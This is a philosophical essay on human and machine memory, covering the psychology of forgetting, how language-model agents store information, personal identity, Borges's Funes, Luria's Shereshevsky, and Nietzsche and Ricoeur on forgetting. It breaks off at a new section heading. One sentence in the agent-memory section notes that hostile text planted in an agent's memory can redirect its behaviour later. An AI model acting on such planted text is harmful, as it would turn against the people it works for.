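# Perfect Recall, Forgetting and Identity in Humans and Machines

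## Human memory, machine memory and identity over time

People forget most of what happens to them, while computers keep what they receive unless someone arranges otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes these as opposite defaults. The difference now matters in practice because AI systems hold long conversations with people and keep records of them. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that human beings could not think, act, forgive or be themselves without forgetting. If they are right, a machine that keeps everything may lack something that people have. Otherwise, its records may give it the continuity over time that earlier software lacked.

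Suppose two sisters fell out by text message ten years ago over the sale of their mother's house. The elder remembers that it was winter, that she sat crying in a parked car, and that her sister called her greedy, or perhaps only implied it. She doesn't remember what she wrote back. The sisters have since made up, and this has changed how she remembers the quarrel, which now seems smaller and partly funny. Her AI assistant, which has her old messages, can reproduce the whole exchange with dates and times, including the word her sister used. That record will stay the same until somebody changes or deletes it. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, note that engineers have to build forgetting into such systems, with time limits or rules of decay, whereas people need diaries and photographs to keep from forgetting.

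### Kinds of human memory

The elder sister's memory of the parked car is episodic, meaning that she remembers a particular event from her own past and to some degree relives it. Semantic memory is memory for facts, including facts about oneself, without the reliving. Her knowledge that the house had three bedrooms and that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic.

Memories of one's own past can be semantic as well as episodic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows he visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child only because his parents later told him. His memory of the visit is semantic, even though he was there. The psychologist Endel Tulving, whose terms these are, at first defined episodic memory by its content, as a record of what happened, where and when. He later defined it by the experience of remembering. The CN Tower case shows one reason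 to do so, since a person can know what happened, where and when as plain facts, without remembering the event itself.

A transcript records much of the "what" and "when" of past events, so under the older definition the assistant would almost automatically count as having episodic memory. Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, object to how freely AI researchers use the term. Researchers who study animal behaviour often write only of "episodic-like" memory because they are unsure whether animals relive anything, and a reader who compared the two literatures might conclude that the case for episodic memory is stronger in software than in animals. Boyle and Blomkvist propose "event memory" instead, for a stored, integrated record of a past event that may lack any sense of reliving or of oneself as the memory's author. They also object on ethical grounds, because episodic memory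 plays a part in ethical thinking and a careless label makes machines sound more human than anyone has reason to believe they are.

The usual list of memory types also includes procedural memory, which is used in riding a bicycle, and working memory, which holds a few items in mind for present use. Autobiographical memory is broader and, on most accounts, draws on several of these types. It covers single scenes, whole periods of a life, and the course of the life overall.

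### Two ways of forgetting

Psychologists describe remembering in three steps. Encoding turns an experience into a memory trace, which is whatever the experience leaves behind that later helps produce the memory of it. Storage keeps the trace, and retrieval brings it back into use. When a person fails to remember something she once knew, the information may be gone (erasure), or it may still be in storage but not come to mind (inaccessibility). Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that a person cannot recall when she wants it, but recalls on a later occasion or recognises at once among other names.

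Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, showed the difference between available and accessible memories. They played recorded word lists to high-school pupils in the Toronto area and analysed the answers of 929 of them. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words to a category. The recording named each category before its members, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon", and the pupils had to remember only the members. For the recall test, half of each class had only blank numbered lines, while the other half had answer pages printed with the category names. Both halves had heard the same words under the same conditions until the test, so any difference in their answers had to come from retrieval.

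Pupils given the printed category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The largest difference was on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where the names raised average recall by 126%, from about 16 words to about 35. When pupils who had begun with blank lines received the names for a second attempt, most groups recalled words they had missed minutes earlier. Guessing explains little of the improvement. Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that, on the list with the smallest significant difference, lucky guesses would add about 0.16 of a word, less than a tenth of the actual gain. The names seem to have helped pupils recall words from more categories, since pupils who recalled any word from a category of several recalled about 2.3 on average, with or without the names.

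Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment shows that failure to recall something is poor evidence that nothing of it remains in memory. They allowed that some traces may have decayed or been displaced by later words. The experiment also tested word lists after only a few minutes, so it cannot settle how much of a quarrel remains in memory after ten years.

It also shows that perfect recall, the idealised ability to bring back every past experience accurately, requires both complete storage and complete access. Lossless memory, meaning storage that preserves the original exactly, provides only the first. For example, an archive may hold the sisters' messages intact while the assistant's search returns messages from the wrong week.

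Software can forget in two ways. *Deep Research (2025)*, a survey, describes a memory design called TiM, which has a command to delete unwanted entries, and another called Zep, which marks outdated entries as invalid but keeps them. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) compares deletion in a computer to drinking from Lethe, the river of Greek myth whose water made souls forget their former lives. Human memories fade on their own, or people turn their attention away from them, but people seem unable to erase a memory by choice.

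### Where a language-model agent keeps information

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. An agent is such a model plus software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The model alone carries nothing over from one use to the next; *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it "natively stateless". Any continuity an agent has depends on information in one of three places.

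Parametric memory is information in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compresses patterns from a vast body of text into the weights and then normally stops, so they hold nothing about later events. The weights encode knowledge as probabilities rather than separate records, and Liang and colleagues link this to models' tendency to state falsehoods when they lack firm evidence. The sisters' quarrel is not in the weights unless somebody trained the model on their messages.

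Contextual memory is the text in the model's current input, which it can use directly. The maximum length of this input, called the context window, is now millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in leading models. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a task's open files and unfinished plans are lost when the window resets, unless the agent has saved them elsewhere. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window does not solve this, because it still provides no storage that lasts from one session to the next.

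Retrieved memory consists of records stored outside the model, including the old messages. The surrounding software adds them to the model's input when it rates them as relevant. The records may be plain text, a database searched by similarity of meaning, or a graph linking people and events. According to *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), designers can add, revise, merge and delete such records and keep earlier versions, while weights are harder to inspect and edit.

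In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) use terms from psychology to describe how information moves between these places. Encoding copies material from the input to the outside store, retrieval brings it back, and consolidation trains the model's weights on stored episodes. They want agents to have all three processes because each place falls short of human episodic memory. The input does not last, outside records often lack the circumstances in which they arose, and weights are poorly suited to learning from a single event. Han and colleagues use much of the same vocabulary but warn that the shared terms are not evidence that human and machine memory are equivalent.

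When the elder sister asks what she wrote back, the software searches the archive and copies some messages into the model's input. The model composes an answer from those messages and from whatever its weights contribute, so the reply can be inexact even when the archive is exact, though how often this happens has to be measured.

People usually describe machine memory as lossless and as something others can edit and copy. These three properties fit the archive best. A model's weights, for example, can be copied perfectly, but they are nothing like a lossless record of the text the model was trained on. Editing raises the question of provenance, the record of where a stored memory came from and who has changed it. Provenance matters because, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes, hostile text that gets into an agent's memory can redirect the agent's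 behaviour long afterwards.

People can also own lossless, editable, copyable records. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook, and argued that under suitable conditions the notebook is literally part of his memory. Critics answer that human memory partly rebuilds the past with each recall, whereas a notebook's entries stay fixed. The elder sister relies on her phone much as Otto relies on his notebook, and if Clark and Chalmers are right, the skull does not neatly separate human memory from machine memory.

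### The same individual and the same sort of person

The elder sister may say that she is a different person from the woman who wrote those messages, while taking for granted that she wrote them herself. She means that her self-conception has changed, which is how she sees her traits, roles and values and the story she tells of her life. Her numerical identity has not changed, because she is still one and the same individual, not just a very similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates the two because someone can become "a different person" in the everyday sense only if the same individual is there before and after. A self-conception can also be false, since a man convinced that he is Napoleon may think of being an emperor as central to who he is.

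Numerical identity and the sense of being the same person are different things, and memory could matter to one and not the other. A tradition going back to John Locke explains numerical identity by memory or some wider psychological continuity, while rival accounts explain it by the survival of the body or the living organism. The philosopher Marya Schechtman is concerned with the sense of being the same person, which she thinks depends on how autobiographical memory condenses scattered moments into a coherent story. Condensing leaves out detail, so a theory like hers gives that loss a role, which a theory of numerical identity alone need not do. Evidence of identity is a separate matter. Matching fingerprints may prove that the accused is the burglar, but they don't make him the same man. Similarly, a transcript can show who wrote a message without explaining what makes its author the same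 person as the woman reading it today.

Some AI agents have something like a self-conception, stored in a file. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation populated by language-model agents, each agent has a fixed initial profile and an editable current one, both listing values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Memories of events are stored separately. When enough important new memories have accumulated, the software shows the model both profiles and a selection of those memories, and the model may then rewrite the current profile. This changes how the agent describes itself, but doesn't settle whether it is still the same agent. That question becomes harder when agents can be copied. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* asks which of two copies would be the original. The answer depends on what counts as the agent: the weights, the running program, the stored records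 or some combination of them.

### How strong is the claim about forgetting?

"People need to forget" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute turns on which.

The mildest claim is that forgetting is useful. In *Why AI must learn to forget*, Boyle concedes that it has drawbacks, such as the embarrassment of greeting a philosopher as a stranger after a long conference dinner together, but argues that it smooths social life and helps memory work well. Boyle also doubts that infallible memory is feasible in any finite system, but this is a separate point, because an unavoidable limit may not be beneficial.

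A stronger version of the claim is that forgetting is causally necessary for creatures with human brains, because such brains work in a way that would leave a person who forgot nothing unable to think, act or keep a stable sense of self. A person who forgot nothing and still managed well would refute this claim, but a machine that did so would not, because the claim is about brains.

The strongest version holds that forgetting is part of what makes something a person, so that necessarily, something is a person only if it forgets. This claim covers every possible person, including those no survey of human beings could reach, so a single coherent description of even an imaginary person who forgets nothing would refute it. Only this version directly implies that a machine with perfect recall could not be a person, whatever else it could do.

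Writers do not always distinguish these. Dorri and Zwick say that forgetting plays a "constitutive role" in allowing relationships to evolve. They cite research on how fading memories make forgiveness and changes of identity easier, which supports the claim that forgetting is useful and perhaps causally necessary, but does not show that a relationship without forgetting is impossible. Each version of the claim also depends on which kind of forgetting is meant. If the elder sister's peace with her sister requires only that the worst message stay out of mind, then the memory trace can survive, and an archive that nobody opens might work just as well.

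There are three main answers to whether more memory makes an AI's persistence more like a person's. The first is that it does, because lasting records supply the continuity that a stateless model lacks. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) takes this view and proposes spreading an agent's identity over several stores, so that damage to one does not destroy it. The second is that more memory weakens the resemblance, because forgetting is part of what makes a human life coherent, and exact records that others can edit and copy work entirely differently. The third is that this contrast between human and machine memory is mistaken, since people may store far more than they can recall and machines may lose far more than their archives suggest.

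## Borges's Funes and the claim that thought requires forgetting

The best-known fictional person who forgets nothing is Ireneo Funes, a young Uruguayan in the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges's short story *Funes, el memorioso* (1942), known in English as "Funes the Memorious". Funes remembers everything he perceives, but the narrator suspects that he is not very capable of thought. Writers on memory often cite the story to support the view that thought requires forgetting. The story can help readers decide whether a person who forgets nothing is conceivable and whether such a person would have to be unable to think, but it cannot establish how human brains work.

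### The story

The narrator first sees Funes in 1884, as a boy running along a high brick pavement in Fray Bentos. The narrator's cousin shouts to ask the time, and Funes answers, without looking at the sky, that it is four minutes to eight. When the narrator comes back three years later, a horse has thrown Funes and left him paralysed. Funes hardly minds, because when he came round after the fall, the present and even his oldest and most trivial memories had become almost unbearably rich and sharp.

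Funes asks to borrow some Latin books, though he knows no Latin. The narrator sends him a volume of Pliny's *Natural History* and a Latin dictionary, expecting him to find out how hard the language is. On his last evening in town, the narrator goes to collect the books and hears Funes in the dark, reciting Pliny's chapter on memory, and the two talk until dawn.

Funes sees every shoot and grape on a vine as readily as other people see three glasses on a table. He remembers the shapes of the clouds at dawn on 30 April 1882 and can compare them with the marbling on a book he saw once. Two or three times he has reconstructed a whole day from memory, which took a whole day each time. In *La funesta inmediación*, Grassi (2020) reads the story as a warning against the wish for total knowledge, and describes a map so exact that it coincides with its territory and stops being a map. Funes's day-long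 recollections have the same fault, because they repeat the day without shortening it.

Funes has also invented a number system in which each number has its own name. He calls 7,013 "Máximo Pérez", 7,014 "the railroad" and 500 "nine", and within a few days he had passed 24,000. The narrator protests that this is the opposite of a system, because "365" can be broken down into three hundreds, six tens and five ones, and "the railroad" can't. Funes doesn't understand, or doesn't want to. He also finds it hard to accept that "dog" covers so many animals of different sizes and shapes, and it annoys him that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog he saw from the front at 3:15. His own face in the mirror surprises him every time he sees it.

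Funes sleeps badly because he can picture every crack in the houses around him. To fall asleep, he turns his face towards new houses he has never seen, which he can imagine as plain blackness. Borges took this from his own life. In *"Funes the Memorious" and Other Cases of Extraordinary Memory*, the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga quotes an interview in which Borges described lying awake in a hotel, trying in vain to forget his body, the furniture, the gardens and the streets outside. Quian Quiroga contrasts the story with Pliny, who thought a great memory was a blessing. Funes compares his own memory to a rubbish heap, and he dies at 21 of congestion of the lungs.

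Near the end of the story, the narrator says that Funes had learned English, French, Portuguese and Latin without effort but was probably not very capable of thought, because "to think is to forget differences", to generalise and to abstract.

### The argument in steps

The narrator leaves most of his reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it might run like this:

1. Thinking requires general ideas, such as the idea of a dog.
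2. To use a general idea is to treat different things as alike.
3. To treat different things as alike, a thinker has to forget the differences between them.
4. A person with perfect recall forgets no differences.
5. So a person with perfect recall cannot think.

The argument is appealing partly because Funes has several troubles at once. He remembers everything, all of it intrudes on him, and he has difficulty treating different things as alike. The details of the story don't support the assumption, which readers usually make, that the first trouble causes the other two.

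Funes saw the clouds of 1882 at least two years before his accident, when by his own account he forgot almost everything. If he can describe them after the accident, the memory must have been stored but inaccessible until then. So the young Funes already stored much more than he could recall, and it did him no harm.

The example of the dog supports the same conclusion. Anybody who sees a dog from the side at 3:14 can still remember that view when they see it from the front at 3:15, so Funes needs no special memory to notice the difference. He is unusual in how much the difference matters to him. His eyesight may be as much to blame as his memory, since the fall sharpened both and he can now see tooth decay advancing.

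The things that keep Funes awake, however, do involve what comes to mind, and they make the best case for forgetting. William James had made this case half a century earlier in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In a passage that Quian Quiroga quotes, James wrote that if we remembered everything, we should usually be "as ill off as if we remembered nothing", because recalling a stretch of time would take as long as living through it had, and our thinking would never get any further. Funes's reconstructed days fit this argument so well that James may be one of the story's sources. Borges's father taught psychology and introduced his son to James's work.

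James's point is that recalling everything can leave a person as badly off as recalling nothing. Suppose the elder sister from the quarrel over the house has to decide whether to lend the younger one money. She needs perhaps three memories out of forty years. If every lunch and phone call came to mind first, all equally vivid, she would be no better able to decide than a stranger.

James's reason, though, supports a limit on what comes to mind. He then quotes the French psychologist Théodule Ribot, who held that to remember anything, people must totally forget a great many of their past states of consciousness and momentarily forget many more. Momentary forgetting would be enough to solve the elder sister's problem. As long as the lunches don't come to mind while she decides, whether she still has them stored in memory doesn't affect her decision.

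### Does Funes lack general ideas?

Funes does a good deal of thinking, though he is supposedly incapable of it. He goes through Pliny's examples of remarkable memory, such as Cyrus, who could name every soldier in his armies, and is surprised that people find them remarkable. That reaction requires some idea of what the examples have in common. He sees that clouds, marbled paper and foam resemble one another. He starts his number system because he dislikes the fact that "thirty-three" takes two figures, then applies the same solution to all the other numbers, which is generalising, even if the result is useless. He also plans to reduce each day of his life to about 70,000 memories and label them with numbers, but gives this up after working out that it would be pointless and that he would die before he had finished with his childhood.

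Funes's command of languages is even harder to explain. In *Borges' Refutation of Nominalism*, the philosopher Jon Stewart (1996) points out that someone might memorize every dative ending and still be unable to use them without the rule for when a dative is needed. He also doubts that Funes could cope with words such as "justice", or tell "dog" from "wolf". It seems simpler to suppose that Funes has general ideas and finds them irritating than to conclude that the story is inconsistent. He could not be annoyed that the dog has the same name at 3:14 and 3:15 unless he knew that it was the same dog.

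The narrator also hedges. He says that Funes was "almost" incapable of general ideas, and that he "suspects" Funes couldn't think much. He is recalling one night's conversation half a century later, and admits that he has lost the exact words. Borges first sketched the character in *A Fragment on Joyce* (1941), where somebody explains after the young man's death that he was perhaps the only lucid man on earth.

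A single coherent counterexample would refute the strongest version of the claim that thought requires forgetting. Funes comes close to being one, because he talks, makes plans and gives them up. Borges's description of him may not be fully coherent, for the reasons Stewart gives about grammar. But the story is at least as useful to opponents of the strong claim as to its supporters.

Stewart thinks the story refutes nominalism, which he describes as the view that only particular things are real and that general concepts exist only in the mind. John Locke had considered a language with a separate name for every stone and bird, but rejected it because nobody could remember all the names, other people wouldn't understand them, and they wouldn't add to knowledge, which depends on sorting things into kinds. Borges removes the problem of remembering by giving Funes an infallible memory, but Funes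 still rejects a similar language, because he finds it too general. A leaf looks different every time he sees it, so it would need a new name each time. Even a proper name therefore groups many different appearances together, and a mind that grouped nothing couldn't identify a single dog.

That is a good argument that thought needs generality, but a weaker one against nominalism. The nominalists Stewart describes agree that people form the concept "dog" from the dogs they meet, and deny only that anything outside the mind corresponds to it. Stewart introduces forgetting only in the last step, by moving from overlooking differences to "a kind of ignorance or forgetfulness" as though they were the same.

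### Losing a difference and ignoring it

Ignoring a difference isn't the same as forgetting it. A vet looking at a spaniel and a greyhound can see how they differ and still call them both dogs. She hasn't forgotten the differences; they just don't affect whether the word applies. She will need them a minute later to work out the drug dose for each animal.

The vet example shows that "forget" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. If forgetting a difference means losing it from memory, the example makes step 3 false. If it means only ignoring the difference, step 3 is true, but step 4 would then have to say that a person with perfect recall can never ignore anything, which perfect recall doesn't imply. The ambiguity also appears in English translation. Borges's verb is *olvidar*, to forget, but *What Jorge Luis Borges Knew About Knowing*, in The American Scholar, quotes a version in which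 to think is "to ignore (or forget) differences".

The same article describes an experiment in which people did keep such differences. The psychologist Dale Barr and his colleagues recruited pairs of friends at a university. One friend read out a classmate's name, and the other had to find the classmate among several photographs while the researchers tracked her eye movements. She found the right face faster when her friend spoke the name than when the experimenter did, but only if both friends knew the classmate. People seem to store how a particular person says a particular word. They also easily recognise the word when a stranger says it, so keeping this much detail doesn't stop them from generalising. The experiment can't show what would happen to someone who kept every such detail.

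The narrator may be assuming that concepts form through forgetting, as memories of many dogs wear away until only what the dogs share is left. Other accounts of concepts don't require forgetting. Perone, in *Generalisation, Kant's schematism and Borges' Funes el memorioso*, explains that Kant held no single image of a triangle could match the concept, because every image is of some particular triangle. Kant thought the mind has a general procedure for producing suitable images. If the concept of a dog is something like that, learning it adds an ability without removing any memories. Psychologists have also built formal models that store every example they are given and still sort new ones into categories.

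A defender of the narrator can grant all of this and reply that Funes can't ignore differences *because* he can't forget them. People can ignore details only if some matter less than others, and forgetting ordinarily does much of this sorting without effort. By evening, most people would remember the dog but not the angle of its head. Someone for whom every detail stayed equally vivid would have to sort them deliberately, one at a time, a task that Funes considers and abandons.

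I think this is the best reply available, but it changes the claim to one that thinkers have to select, and that people do much of their selecting by forgetting. That may well be true of human brains, but a mind that kept everything could select by attention or present interest instead. The reply also relies on every detail being equally vivid and impossible to shut out, a condition particular to Funes. Perfect recall is an ability, and a person might have it without having to use it all the time.

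### Shereshevsky

The real person writers most often compare with Funes is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow reporter and later stage performer whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied for some thirty years. Neither case seems to have inspired the other. Mecacci (2013), in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky*, notes that Luria's book about Shereshevsky came out in 1968, long after Borges's story, and that no evidence shows Borges influenced Luria.

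Shereshevsky's editor sent him to be tested after noticing that he never took notes. Luria reports in *The Making of Mind* that he could find no limit to how much Shereshevsky remembered or for how long. Every word turned into a picture, and for long lists Shereshevsky placed the pictures along an imagined street and then walked down it. He also had strong synaesthesia, an involuntary mixing of the senses, so words had tastes and weights, and a wrong word felt wrong. A 1968 review of Luria's book in The New York Review of Books says that in one of his rare mistakes he left out "egg" because he had put it against a white wall and walked past it.

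These pictures got in the way when he read. If a sentence described a man leaning against a tree, he pictured a wood. If the man then turned out to be looking into a shop window, he had to start again. He could not follow poetry, because each phrase produced an image that clashed with the one before it. He could only think of "nothing" by picturing something. He once memorised a chart whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, without noticing the pattern. His trouble with faces resembled Funes's. The tutoring site Edublox quotes him as finding them "so changeable" that different expressions on one face confused him.

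For a time, Luria's mnemonist also had trouble forgetting. Numbers from earlier shows kept appearing on the blackboard he imagined, and writing them down and burning the paper didn't help. Then one evening he realised that a chart of numbers stayed away if he didn't want to see it. This is closer to James's momentary forgetting than to erasure, since nothing in Luria's account suggests that the numbers were gone.

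Later research has made Shereshevsky look less like Funes. A nephew told Reed Johnson, for the *New Yorker* article *The Mystery of S., the Man with an Impossible Memory*, that Shereshevsky could be forgetful about things he hadn't tried to memorise, and that he practised for hours a day before his performances. He was a phenomenal memoriser, which is different from recalling most days of one's life, as people with highly superior autobiographical memory do. The basic facts of his life are still in dispute. Johnson found that Shereshevsky dated his first meeting with Luria to April 1929, some years later than Luria did. Mecacci says Shereshevsky was born in Torzhok in 1896, while *History Today*'s *The Death of a Mnemonist* gives Rezhitsa in the 1880s.

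Shereshevsky's trouble with abstraction may also have been narrower than its reputation suggests. Luria says that he solved problems faster than most people when he could picture them, and that he caught contradictions that writers had missed in their own stories. The 1968 reviewer noticed that Shereshevsky claimed a good grasp of economic affairs, and that his own descriptions are full of the faded metaphors that baffled him in other people's sentences. The reviewer also found gaps and inconsistencies in Luria's reporting, including an interval described as eight years that was four according to the dates. According to Mecacci, Luria discussed some of the problem-solving results only briefly, and no one had yet studied the full file in his archive.

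Shereshevsky did forget things, so his case can't show what happens to a person who doesn't. He also had both an extraordinary memory and a habit of turning every word into a picture, and the pictures confused him in the sentence about the shop window. Somebody with the same imagery and an ordinary memory might have been confused too. The 1968 reviewer suggested that most people may have had to weaken this sort of exact, sequential memory to organise what they know. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require people who have this kind of memory and don't turn words into pictures.

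## Nietzsche and Ricoeur on forgetting as a condition of action

Borges's narrator doubts that a person who forgets nothing could think. Almost seventy years earlier, in *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (1874), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche had concluded that such a person could hardly act. Action is a better starting point than thought for the case for forgetting, because anyone who acts has to do one thing and leave the rest undone, whereas a vet can call two animals dogs while remembering every difference between them.

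### The herd and the man who cannot forget

Nietzsche begins with a grazing herd whose animals have no idea of yesterday or today, and so are never melancholy. A man envies them and asks one why it never tells him about its happiness. The animal would like to answer that it always forgets at once what it wanted to say, but it has already forgotten this answer and stays silent. Past moments are gone for good for the animal, but they return to the man like ghosts and disturb later moments.

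Nietzsche then takes the extreme case of a person with no power to forget. This person would see change everywhere. He would stop believing in his own existence, because everything would dissolve into moving points, and like a true pupil of Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who taught that all things flow, he would hardly dare to lift a finger. (Aristotle reports that one real follower of Heraclitus, Cratylus, gave up speaking and only moved his finger, so Nietzsche's man is slightly worse off.)

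This argument is weak because someone who remembered everything would remember what had stayed the same, such as her own handwriting and the view from her kitchen, as well as what had changed.

Nietzsche makes a better argument a little later, when he compares two people. One has an outlook as narrow as an Alpine valley and is wrong about many things, but is in excellent health. The other is fairer and far better informed, but falls ill because the limits of what he takes into account keep shifting and his scruples keep him from wanting anything strongly.

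Nietzsche calls such a limit a horizon. He holds that every living thing needs one to be healthy, and that people who achieve something have a very narrow one. He describes a man gripped by passion for a woman or an idea, who feels blind when he looks back and hears other people's concerns as dull noise. In Ian Johnston's 2010 translation, the man of action "forgets most things in order to do one thing". Nietzsche thinks artists finish pictures and generals win victories only in this condition. He also admits that it is unjust and produces wicked acts as well as good ones.

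This man's memory still works, though. Nietzsche says it turns tirelessly in a circle and is too weak to leap out of it. The man presumably still knows his mother's name, but he "forgets" most things in the sense that they no longer move him or come to mind.

Nietzsche's boldest claim about forgetting is that a creature can live almost without memory, as the herd does, but cannot live at all without forgetting. He says that how much a person must forget depends on their plastic force (plastic power in other translations), the power to grow in one's own way, to absorb and reshape what is past or foreign, to heal wounds and to replace what is lost. People with very little of it can bleed to death from a single small injustice, as if from a scratch. Others come through disasters, and even their own wicked acts, with a fairly quiet conscience.

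At the far end of this scale, Nietzsche imagines a nature so strong that no amount of history could harm it. It would take in the whole past and turn it into blood, forgetting only what it couldn't absorb. This is in tension with his bold statement, because it makes forgetting a remedy for limited strength. A stronger person needs to forget less, and a person who could absorb everything wouldn't need to forget at all. His argument therefore supports a claim about creatures with limited strength, such as human beings, but leaves open whether every possible agent must forget.

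Nietzsche also gives no way to tell the right proportion of the historical to the unhistorical. He says that health needs both equally, then that the unhistorical is more basic. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, in *Memory, History, Forgetting* (2000), complains that Nietzsche never strikes the balance between use and harm that his title leads readers to expect.

### The doorkeeper and the promise

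Thirteen years later, in the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche returned to forgetting, this time as an obstacle. He asked how nature could have bred an animal that makes promises, given how forgetful the animal is.

Nietzsche calls forgetting an active and positive power, whereas people usually take it for inertia, in which impressions simply wear off. He says that while a person is "digesting" an experience, it enters consciousness no more than the work of the stomach does. Active forgetting is like a doorkeeper ("sentinel" in Horace Samuel's English version) who shuts the doors and windows of consciousness for a time, which keeps out the noise of the body's lower workings and leaves room for new things, above all for governing, foresight and planning. Nietzsche compares someone whose doorkeeper has failed to a man with bad digestion, who can never be done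 with anything.

Nietzsche compares forgetting to a doorkeeper who shuts the doors only temporarily, so what waits outside still exists. His comparison with digestion is less clear. Digestion destroys food as it feeds the body, so perhaps forgetting destroys the exact record of an experience and leaves only its effect on the person. But Nietzsche uses this comparison to explain why people don't notice the process, and his point that forgetting makes room for planning would hold whether or not it destroyed anything.

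"Active" does not mean deliberate, either. Elliott argues in *What is 'Active' Forgetting in Nietzsche's Genealogy II, 1?* that the doorkeeper is an unconscious or preconscious faculty. On this reading, a woman who burns old letters, or resolves never to think about a quarrel again, is not actively forgetting in Nietzsche's sense. Shereshevsky's attempt to get rid of his charts by burning them was deliberate, and it failed.

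According to Nietzsche, human beings have developed a power opposed to forgetting, which suspends it where they have made a promise. He calls this power a memory of the will and distinguishes it from being unable to shake off an impression. Someone who can't forget, whom Nietzsche compares to a man with bad digestion, also remembers his word, but only because he can't get rid of it. Someone with a memory of the will goes on willing what she once willed, so that many new events, and even new decisions, can come between "I will" and the act without breaking the connection.

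To promise, a person must be able to distinguish the necessary from the accidental, think in terms of causes, and treat something distant as if it were present. She must also have become predictable enough to vouch for what she will do. Nietzsche admires the rare person who can do all this, who promises slowly and seldom and keeps her word even against fate.

Suppose in January the elder sister promises to help the younger one move house in June. For most of the next five months the promise has to stay out of her mind, or she would get little else done. In June she has to remember it and still want to keep it. So she needs both of Nietzsche's powers. A diary could supply only part of the second, since she might read the entry, agree that she had promised, and stay at home.

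Nietzsche also theorizes that this memory came from pain. He cites what he calls the oldest psychology in the world, that only what never stops hurting stays in the memory, and lists old German punishments such as stoning, breaking on the wheel and boiling in oil or wine. Seeing these, he says, helped people remember five or six things they had promised not to do. He treats the harshness of early penal law as a measure of how hard people found it to remember. This is guesswork, because rulers might have used the same punishments on people who remembered the law and broke it anyway. But his analysis of what promising requires doesn't depend on this history, and it is the more useful part of the essay.

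### Memories lost and memories in reserve

Nietzsche says little about what happens to the things we forget, while Ricoeur devotes a long chapter to the question. He distinguishes three kinds of trace that an event can leave: a written document, a change in the brain, and an impression in the mind. Fire can destroy the document, and injury or disease can destroy the trace in the brain. Ricoeur calls this erasure forgetting by the effacement of traces, and people dread it much as they dread ageing and death. He contrasts this with a forgetting "kept in reserve", in which the impression lasts but is temporarily inaccessible to consciousness.

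Ricoeur's evidence for the reserve is the experience of recognition. An image comes back after many years, and the person thinks, "That's her!" The memory had been absent, but the person could recognise it only if something of the first impression had lasted. Ricoeur concludes that people forget less than they think or fear.

Ricoeur concedes that nobody observes a memory surviving; people infer that it survived once it has returned. The argument therefore covers only the memories that come back. Recognition can also be wrong, as when somebody mistakes a distant tree for a person she knows. Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils, who recalled missing words when they saw the category names, are better evidence for the same modest conclusion. Ricoeur thinks that no human being can settle how much of the past is gone and how much could still return.

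The idea of a reserve comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whose *Matter and Memory* (1896) Ricoeur follows closely. Bergson thought that a person's whole past survives. In his view, the body, including the brain, serves only action, and ordinary consciousness is "attention to life", which lets in whatever helps with the present task. He pictured memory as a cone standing on its point, with all of a person's memories at the base and the present moment, where the person acts, at the point. A person has to step back from action, as in a dream, to wander among the memories at the base. Somebody who dreamed his life instead of living it would have endless details of his past before him, rather as Funes does in his dark room. Bergson thought that the brain helps to call up the useful memory but does more to keep the others away for the time being.

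Bergson agrees with Nietzsche that action shuts out most of the past, but he also believes that none of the past is lost. The second claim goes far beyond the evidence, but it is consistent with the first.

Ricoeur extends the word "forgotten" to memories that survive in reserve, because they go unnoticed and have no effect until something calls them up. Bergson seems to have thought of forgetting only as effacement. Ricoeur's reserve includes skills, vocabulary and the rules of grammar. A woman speaking Hungarian doesn't think of the lessons in which she learned it, and would speak worse if she did, but she couldn't speak it at all if what she learned had vanished. The reserve therefore supports everyday action. Ricoeur thinks Bergson separated acting from remembering too sharply, since to recognise something is to bring the past back into what one is doing.

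A memory that stays out of mind can also harm a person. Ricoeur takes the idea of blocked memory from Sigmund Freud, who noticed that some patients repeated a painful past instead of remembering it. They still had the memory but couldn't recall it, and it appeared in their symptoms. The elder sister might pick the same fight with every colleague who reminded her of her sister, without seeing why. If this happens, shutting a memory out doesn't guarantee that it stops affecting what a person does, which is a problem for Nietzsche's picture of forgetting as a doorkeeper.

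Manipulated memory is possible because every story has to leave things out, and people in power can use this to impose an official version. Ricoeur's main example is the historian Henry Rousso's study of France after the Second World War. For years a myth of general resistance obscured the record of the Vichy regime, until the film *The Sorrow and the Pity* helped to break the myth. Ricoeur holds citizens partly responsible for this kind of forgetting, because they often prefer not to know.

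Commanded forgetting is forgetting that the state imposes, especially through amnesty. In 403 BC, for example, Athens forbade its citizens to recall the wrongs of their civil war. The citizens also swore an oath not to bring up those wrongs, which they would not have needed to do if they had forgotten them.

Waldenfels (2019), in *Paul Ricœur*, thinks Ricoeur still gave forgetting too small a part in the stories people tell. Waldenfels treats forgetting as something that happens to people and forces them to respond, whereas Nietzsche compares it to a vigilant doorkeeper. If forgetting just happens to people, they may forget promises as well as insults, and they can't count on it to clear the way for action.

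### Forgetting in order to become someone new

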